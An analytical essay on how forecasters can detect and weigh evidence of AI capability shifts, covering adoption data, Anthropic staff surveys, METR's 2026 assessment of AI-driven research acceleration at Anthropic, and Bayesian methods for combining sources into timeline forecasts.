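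Survey results also differ on whether people are using AI more often. Epoch AI cites a Pew survey that found hardly any change in frequency between 2022 and 2024, and a Gallup poll in which frequent use rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in 2025. Using OpenAI's statements, Epoch roughly estimates that tokens per user may have risen up to twentyfold between late 2023 and late 2024. The Pew result and the token estimate could both be right if people used AI about as often as before but for much longer pieces of work. Longer answers to the same requests would also raise the token count. Gallup's result is harder to reconcile with Pew's, though some of the rise may have come in 2025.

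### From more code to more software

Faster coding may not produce a similar rise in finished software. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part four times as fast. Coding then takes 10% of the old total and the other 60% is unchanged, so a release takes 70% as long as before and a team can make 43% more of them. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 67% more releases than at the start, because testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would take as long as before. Someone who tracked AI by counting releases would see a modest improvement and then a smaller one, however good the models became at writing code.

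Employment is an even less direct measure of capability. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, so a count of layoffs would have missed most of the effect. Employers may also hire less because they expect AI to improve, or for reasons unrelated to AI. Turning points in job figures are therefore a poor way to date capability shifts.

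### When adoption stands still

The measures that can show a capability shift early are those in which existing customers can react without anyone's permission. A programmer can switch models or give an agent a longer job on the day a model comes out, and the agent's commits may be public that evening. These measures can also give false alarms, because a giveaway or a new product can move them just as quickly, so a sudden change is best treated as a reason to run a test. Revenue responds later but is harder to attribute to other causes, so it works better as confirmation. Surveys of firms, software releases and employment respond later still, and they mostly show whether an ability has reached ordinary work.

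A flat adoption curve is much weaker evidence than a rising one. Firm surveys usually record only whether each firm uses AI, so the adoption rate doesn't change when a company replaces one chatbot subscription with a thousand agents. The gap that OpenAI reported opened up entirely among firms already counted as AI users. A firm can also know exactly what a model can do and still need a year to benefit, because reorganisation takes time. The people Anthropic interviewed said the most valuable uses often involved rearranging jobs and workplaces around AI.

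Sometimes adoption is flat because the company won't sell the model to the public. Statistics based on ordinary customers could not have reflected Claude Mythos Preview in the months before the public could buy a model of its class.

Low adoption eventually becomes informative. If an ability has been cheap and widely available for ten years and hardly anyone uses it, it probably doesn't work as well as the tests suggest. Low adoption after one year is very weak evidence. With typical Bass model values, a product that everyone in its market will eventually adopt reaches less than 4% of that market in the first year, which a survey of firms could easily miss.

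## AI company staff, who are researchers and users at once

AI company staff may already use their company's unreleased models every day. Adoption figures don't cover these models because the public can't buy them. Staff test the models as researchers and also use them to write code, run experiments and build the next models, so they have a better chance than anyone else of noticing a capability shift early. But their employers profit when investors believe AI is improving quickly.

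### What staff can see and outsiders can't

Public charts don't include models that a company hasn't released. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could place each model on a timeline by the day most employees got access to it.

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Outsiders were therefore late, and they also lacked the data to tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

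Staff also have far more computing power to run a model than ordinary subscribers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at around 10,000 times. That is a loose guess, but even a much smaller gap would let staff try uses that subscribers can't afford.

AI companies can also test models on their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes giving each new model code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

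Another of Anthropic's tests used records of its researchers' working sessions with Claude. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly and asked several models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and the answer from Mythos Preview in 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Models' research judgement was probably improving, but the test doesn't show that it was better than the staff's.

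### Why staff may misjudge

The most obvious problem is money. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was studying it. Enthusiasm could cause a similar problem.

Heavy users also lose their point of comparison. One Anthropic employee had not written any code by hand for about five months. Someone in that position has to guess how long today's work would take without AI, and programmers in METR's first trial guessed badly even though they had recently worked both with and without it.

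Much of the staff's work also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check whether code runs. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding has made human review of the code a new bottleneck. Staff also use AI for some work that nobody would otherwise have done, which inflates estimates of speed. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

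### What staff said in surveys

Anthropic has asked its staff several times how much AI helps them. METR notes that the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. In the Opus 4.5 card, published in November 2025, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. With so few people, one extreme answer can noticeably change the mean. For example, changing one answer from 2 to 10 in a group of 20 raises it by 0.4.

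Outsiders were sceptical of these numbers. In a LessWrong thread by the user wunan, one participant wrote "I basically just don't believe it", citing METR's trial.

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview they produced about 4 times as much as they would have without any AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Taken literally, that definition excludes projects that staff took on only because AI had made them easy, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count such projects, which would inflate their estimates. Anthropic agreed that the true uplift was probably somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

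By October staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The three figures, which rise from 2 to 4 to 12 in less than a year, aren't directly comparable. The first came from a handful of heavy users, the second from a much broader group answering a question about output, and the third from whoever reacted to a message about speed. An increase is believable, since both models and tools improved over this period, but much of its size could be due to changes in who answered and what they thought the question meant.

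METR has two main suggestions for better surveys. Companies could ask about the value of people's work instead of their speed, and they could survey managers or productivity researchers, who may judge gains more soberly than the people doing the work.

### A survey used to rule out a danger

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research. Most of its tests for this had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, which was the threshold. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey could not support such a strong claim.

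The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 first chose a different answer. Anthropic then asked those five to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a "no". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

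The survey's wording may also have led staff to rate the model as less capable. Staff read at the start that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher level in its safety policy, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Questions about speed, by contrast, tend to draw answers that are too high. Staff may therefore overstate how much AI helps them, yet understate what it can do when a high answer would bring stricter rules.

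METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly for other reasons. METR's own tests had found limits to Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a scientific field. In this case, the lack of such reports from outside users was better evidence than the staff survey. A forecaster who took those five employees' first answers at face value would probably have raised a false alarm.

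### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's research from the inside to find out whether progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It didn't test the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

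Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

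When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, so some of the apparent acceleration is earlier progress that the index had missed. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If so, the other companies' scores are misleading, and 1.4 is probably too low for Anthropic.

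METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff could evidently feel that research was going faster, but they did not agree on why. One researcher described trying many more ideas, whereas people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

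METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the acceleration came mainly from people working with AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

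Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

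There are still good reasons to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic paid it nothing apart from free use of its models, and Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. That makes their finding of one more convincing than the same finding from an enthusiast. But all the internal data came from Anthropic, which could refuse requests and dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

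### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Few outside researchers had expected such a large speedup so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The table lists these figures with the staff surveys and METR's result.

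| Source | Date | What the figure describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users at Anthropic | November 2025 | Their own productivity | Median of 2 times |
| Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | Their own output | Median of 4 times |
| Greenblatt | Expectation for 2026 | Pace of AI progress | 1.15 to 1.3 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card | September 2026 | Pace of AI progress | At least 1.5 times |
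| Anthropic staff on Slack | October 2026 | Their own speed | Average of 12 times |
| METR | October 2026 | Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times |

The company's own estimate of pace was closer to METR's result than Greenblatt's was. Given METR's doubts, Greenblatt's upper estimate of 1.3 could still turn out to be right, but most of the plausible range is higher.

Secrecy doesn't fully explain why outsiders were surprised. Anthropic had published estimates of its acceleration in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. They ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, and METR's main figure, seven months later, is close to the bottom of that range. Mowshowitz argues that insiders had been "shouting from the rooftops" and that nobody should have been surprised. Still, outsiders had sound reasons for doubt in April, because the range was very wide, depended heavily on one new model, and came from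 a company with an interest in the answer. The mistake was to discount the direction of the change as well as its size. Some outsiders avoided this mistake. By late July, METR had argued in a note that the uplift for Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than 2 times.

Withheld information mattered more in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the company's public risk report, AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2x overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and judged that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

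The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. The public wording fairly summarized the best guess but hid how close the company was to meeting that definition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had conceded in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already met it.

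### How a large uplift becomes a smaller speed-up

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a large gain for each researcher becomes a much smaller gain for the whole company. Staff who reported a fourfold or twelvefold uplift weren't claiming that models were improving four or twelve times as fast.

AI models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. AI speeds up the search for methods but doesn't directly add training compute. Let s be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods, and suppose AI makes that part go k times as fast. Then

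overall pace = sk + (1 − s)

If half of normal progress comes from methods, k has to be 3 for the overall pace to double. If two-thirds does, k has to be 2.5. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and making them faster doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in which case the pace of finding new methods rises with the square root of the uplift to labour:

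k = √u

Here u is the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers. For k to be between 2 and 3, u has to be between 4 and 9. The next table instead calculates the overall pace from the uplift. The last column covers cases where methods account for half to two-thirds of normal progress.

| Uplift to researchers | Pace of finding new methods | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
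| 9 times | 3 times | 2 to 2.3 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

The March poll, if accurate, implied that Anthropic was progressing about one and a half times as fast as before. That is above Greenblatt's expectation and matches the minimum in the later Opus 5.5 system card. On Cotra's assumptions, the poll implied only a modest speedup, although it looked absurd to people who read it as a claim about the pace of AI progress.

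The October polls fit less well. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, the same formulas imply an uplift of roughly 4 to 6 times, but staff reported 12. Cotra's possible explanation is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of acceleration researchers need an ever larger uplift to keep up the new pace. Cotra suggests that the necessary uplift might now be about 10 times, and is surprised by how well this matches the polls.

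The match isn't strong evidence that the polls were accurate, since Cotra already knew their result and had several assumptions to choose. For example, if labour matters more than experiment compute, so that k rises with u to the power 0.7, doubling the pace takes an initial uplift of only 3.7 to 4.8 times. The staff may also have overrated their speed, as other programmers have. METR's assessment supports the staff's claim that AI was making a large difference to research, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 12.

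A forecaster can use this reasoning without accepting any particular number. Staff are likely to notice their own work speeding up well before new models start to arrive faster, because a large gain in labour productivity speeds up overall progress by much less. For the same reason, a forecaster who uses the staff's estimate of their own speedup as the speedup in AI progress will badly overshoot.

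### Google DeepMind's different answer

Evidence from one company can't show what is happening at the others. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) describes an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

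At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026. If AI writes most of the code at both companies but only one of them has sped up, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the pace of progress. The two companies may use AI differently, or Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. DeepMind could also have missed a small change, since a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 times is hard to see in a noisy index, though a doubling over a full year would be much harder to miss.

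DeepMind's result also counts against the suspicion that AI companies always exaggerate how much AI is speeding them up. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports a November interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, where AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

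Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could supply much of the progress while the overall pace stays the same. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. For now the October report deserves more weight, because it is based on an index and a count of code changes, while "a major factor" could describe a contribution of almost any size.

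## How a forecaster should weight the sources

Google DeepMind's index showed no speed-up in October 2026, but a month later one of the company's leaders credited AI with a major part in its recent gains. Such conflicts are common, and forecasters need a better way to settle them than believing the latest source. They can use Bayes' rule to judge whether a shift has happened, and a weighted average to combine several estimates of its size. The arithmetic is short, but good inputs are hard to find.

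### Has a shift happened?

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a capability shift in any given month. Users report a shift in 80% of the months that have one and in 20% of the months that don't. These numbers and the benchmark figures that follow are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI. Over 100 months, users would report 8 of the 10 real shifts and raise 18 false alarms in the other 90 months. Only 8 of their 26 reports would be right, so a report would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a shift from 10% to 31%.

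Suppose that a benchmark score jumps in 60% of the months with a shift and in 5% of the months without one. If 10 months out of 100 have a shift, that makes 6 real alarms and 4.5 false ones, so a jump raises the chance of a shift from 10% to 57%. Someone who watched only the benchmark would miss twice as many shifts as someone who listened only to users, but could trust each alarm more.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers faster. This ratio, the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, is 4 for the users and 12 for the benchmark. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, or 31%, and multiplying by 12 gives 12 to 9, or 57%. If both signals appear and they are independent, the ratios multiply to 48, and the chance rises to 84%.

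Users' silence is also evidence. They stay silent in 20% of months with a shift and 80% of months without one, so their silence divides the odds of a shift by 4. The table gives the chance of a shift in each case.

| | Users report a shift | Users report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark jumps | 84% | 25% |
| Benchmark doesn't jump | 16% | 1% |

The 84% depends on users judging for themselves. If they only repeat the benchmark news, their reports add nothing, and the chance stays at 57%. More realistically, users might repeat the news after half of all benchmark jumps and judge for themselves after the other half. They would then report a shift after 90% of the jumps that are real and 60% of those that aren't. The likelihood ratio of their reports would fall from 4 to 1.5, and the chance that a shift is real given both signals would be 67%. Their silence after a jump would still divide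 the odds by 4, because users who repeat the news are never silent, so copying makes dissent more informative than agreement.

The date and details of a user's report can show whether it merely repeats a benchmark result. A report that predates the result can't be repeating it, and a report about a job that no benchmark covers probably isn't. Daniel Stenberg's figures for curl are good evidence because AI news doesn't affect whether a security report describes a real flaw.

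The few likelihood ratios that anyone can calculate from real or simulated data are much smaller than 12. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations had a ratio of at most 2.6, which would raise a 10% probability to only 23%. Some sources have a ratio close to 1. For example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

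A short track record can also make a source look more reliable than it is. If an enthusiast raises no false alarms in ten months when no shift occurred, the true monthly false alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). With a hit rate of 60%, the likelihood ratio might then be only 2.3.

The more time, money or disruption an action involves, the higher the chance should be before someone takes it. A 31% chance makes it well worth spending an hour retrying a job that last year's model failed, but probably not worth reorganising a company.

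### How large is the change?

Bayes' rule in this form treats a shift as something that either happened or didn't. But forecasters often have several estimates of the same number, such as how many times faster progress has become. Suppose two sources are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero, and their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂. The correlation between the errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the first source gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate (its typical error, squared) is

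w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose one source estimates that progress is 2 times as fast as before, with a typical error of 0.2, and a second estimates 1.5 times, with a typical error of 0.4. If the errors are independent, the first source gets a weight of 0.16/0.20, or 80%, and the combined estimate is 1.9. The combined estimate has a typical error of 0.18, only slightly lower than the first source's 0.2. A plain average would have a typical error of 0.22, which is worse than using the first source alone.

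If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the first source gets 0.12/0.12, or 100% of the weight. The second source adds nothing, even though it is unbiased and somewhat informative. This happens whenever ρ equals the smaller error divided by the larger one. At higher correlations, the formula gives the worse source a negative weight. That is mathematically correct, but nobody knows ρ for AI sources well enough to rely on it, so a weight of zero is safer.

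Adding more people helps less than it seems to. Ten equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another are together worth only about 1.8 independent ones. METR supplied so many of the published measurements in Costa's audit that the audit's 16 sources were equivalent to only 1.85 equally represented ones. (That figure is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it doesn't show how closely the errors agree.)

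The weights also have to change as the sources' accuracy changes. Kinniment and colleagues at METR wrote in the title of their November 2026 update that relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If the first source's typical error grew from 0.2 to 0.5 as its benchmark tasks became too easy, its weight in the independent case would fall from 80% to 39%.

When forecasters have too few past errors to estimate σ₁, σ₂ and ρ, a plain average is often hard to beat. Economists have found this so regularly that they call it the forecast combination puzzle. Forecasters can start with equal weights and adjust them as they collect track records.

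### Correcting for bias and delay

The formula assumes unbiased sources, so forecasters should correct any known bias before they calculate the weights. In METR's first trial, programmers estimated that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If programmers with the same bias now say that AI makes them 3 times as fast, the corrected figure is about 2.

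That factor came from 16 people using early-2025 tools, so the correction is uncertain. The source's total squared error is the square of its own error plus the square of the correction's uncertainty. If a source has a typical error of 0.2 and its bias is known only to within about 0.3, its total error is √(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.36. In the independent example, its weight would fall from 80% to 55%. A precise survey with a poorly understood bias may therefore deserve little more weight than a rough but unbiased estimate.

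Delay matters in a similar way, because an old figure for a fast-growing quantity is too low. With Mythos Preview, the staff had a head start of three and a half months on the public. If METR's time horizon doubles every 4 months, as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026, it grows by a factor of 2^(3.5/4), or about 1.8, in that time. Outsiders who know only public models should therefore multiply their estimate of the best existing model's time horizon by roughly 1.8.

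Forecasts can also be too early or too late. Todd corrects for this by reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

When a slow source doesn't report a capability shift, that is evidence against the shift only if enough time has passed for the shift to appear in the source's data. Anthropic's January 2026 usage report couldn't have shown the December change in coding agents because its data came from November. Until a source's data could show a shift, the absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the source's long-run record.

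### Google Flu Trends and data whose meaning drifts

Correcting for a bias works only while the bias stays the same, and in usage data it often changes. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its estimates were nearly immediate, while official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two.

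*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Google's engineers had chosen search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance, or because people search for them in winter, such as terms about high-school basketball. Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which came outside the usual season. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 they were more than double the CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

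Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011, and in 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Lazer and colleagues thought these changes had probably increased flu searches without more people being ill. AI companies redesign their products much more often, and a coding agent that starts working in the background can multiply token use overnight.

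Flu Trends was still useful when combined with older CDC figures. Over the period Lazer and colleagues tested, its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a projection from the CDC figures and 0.23 for the two combined. So a fast source whose meaning drifts can deserve some weight, as long as forecasters regularly check it against a slower, more stable source and adjust it. For AI, they could check token counts against a quarterly survey of firms. They should also treat any jump that coincides with a new product or price as unexplained until the next check.

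Benchmarks also drift when testers replace their tasks. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change of scale between the old and new versions of METR's test would require about 31 systems measured on both, but only seven had been measured that way.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its weights

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has explained its reasoning in unusual detail. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues still called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence, despite its flaws. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

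To use the time horizon for this purpose, a forecaster has to guess how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete. Kokotajlo had required a horizon of three years at 80% success, but lowered this to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

The April update gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been good evidence against one, so the claims must count slightly in favour. This is correct as a matter of probability, and they were right to keep the weight small, because some people at AI companies would probably make such claims even if an Automated Coder were not near.

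In the comments under the same post, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that a solid trend in how much AI helps programmers would be significantly better than METR's trend. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) switched to three methods, based on the time horizon, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and the leading company's revenue. Each of the three forecasters chose their own weights. Uplift got the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder. The time horizon is easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability.

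The group used a mixture, which differs from the weighted average above. Suppose one method predicts 2028 and another 2030, each with a typical error of a year, and both get equal weight. If the errors are independent, the weighted average is 2029 with an error of about 0.7 years. A mixture also centres on 2029 but has a spread of 1.4 years, because it allows for either method being wrong. Averaging suits repeated measurements of one quantity, but a mixture better reflects the disagreement between methods that rest on different theories.

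Lifland and colleagues also give a simple version of the uplift method with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the number of months in which uplift minus 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's median inputs were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, for an estimated arrival of May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each.

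| Change to the inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

Each of these values has a reasonable basis. The 1.04 comes from METR's second trial, and Kokotajlo treated it as a rough lower bound because the trial had probably missed much of AI's benefit. The 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey. Kokotajlo settled on 2 after also considering Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, which covered AI research as a whole. The fuller version of the model gives 32 as the required uplift.

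The doubling time rests on weak evidence. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The AI Futures Project notes that the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey. If uplift had started at 1.5, uplift minus 1 would have doubled every 2.7 months.

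Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff matters little unless it has been growing. That is true if staff always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, but if they overstate their whole speed by a constant factor, the trend can look slower than it was. If that factor was 1.2, for example, the true figures were about 1.04 and 3.33, and uplift minus 1 doubled every 1.2 months.

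The revenue method assumes that revenue will keep rising tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters expected Anthropic's revenue growth to slow from 10 times a year, so they used 5 to 7 times. They acknowledged that the method leaves out other factors that affect revenue, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the methods are far from independent, because one person chose the inputs for all of them and each feeds into the same model of how AI progress continues. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's predictions before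 setting the uplift inputs.

The three forecasters also disagreed after using the same model. In August their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead cut to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. Lifland made a similar adjustment because Lifland's own earlier guess of 2030 for a comparable milestone now looked better than an earlier model's prediction of December 2028.

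### What one assessment did to the forecasts

Less than three months after making their August forecasts, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds, and they named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the largest single reason. In November they calculated from it that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

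They now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a whole team of the best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought it likely to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
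| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method has the earliest date and treats the 1.7 as a fact, although METR was very unsure of the size of the acceleration. By Bayes' rule, someone who fully trusted the August model would start with odds of 4 to 96 and need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach 50%. But nobody should have trusted the model that much. If there was a one-in-four chance that it was badly wrong, and a 30% chance of such a speed-up in that case, the starting probability was about 10.5%, and a ratio of 8.5 would be enough. METR's access to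 internal data could plausibly justify a ratio of that size, although outsiders cannot check this. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

*Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people re-evaluating their timelines in response to METR's assessment, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Since they were all reacting to the same assessment, each adds only a judgement on how convincing it is.

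### Objections to relying on METR

Anthropic's redactions make that judgement difficult. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for thinking AI caused most of the current acceleration are redacted. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything would let more people weigh the evidence but might not settle the question.

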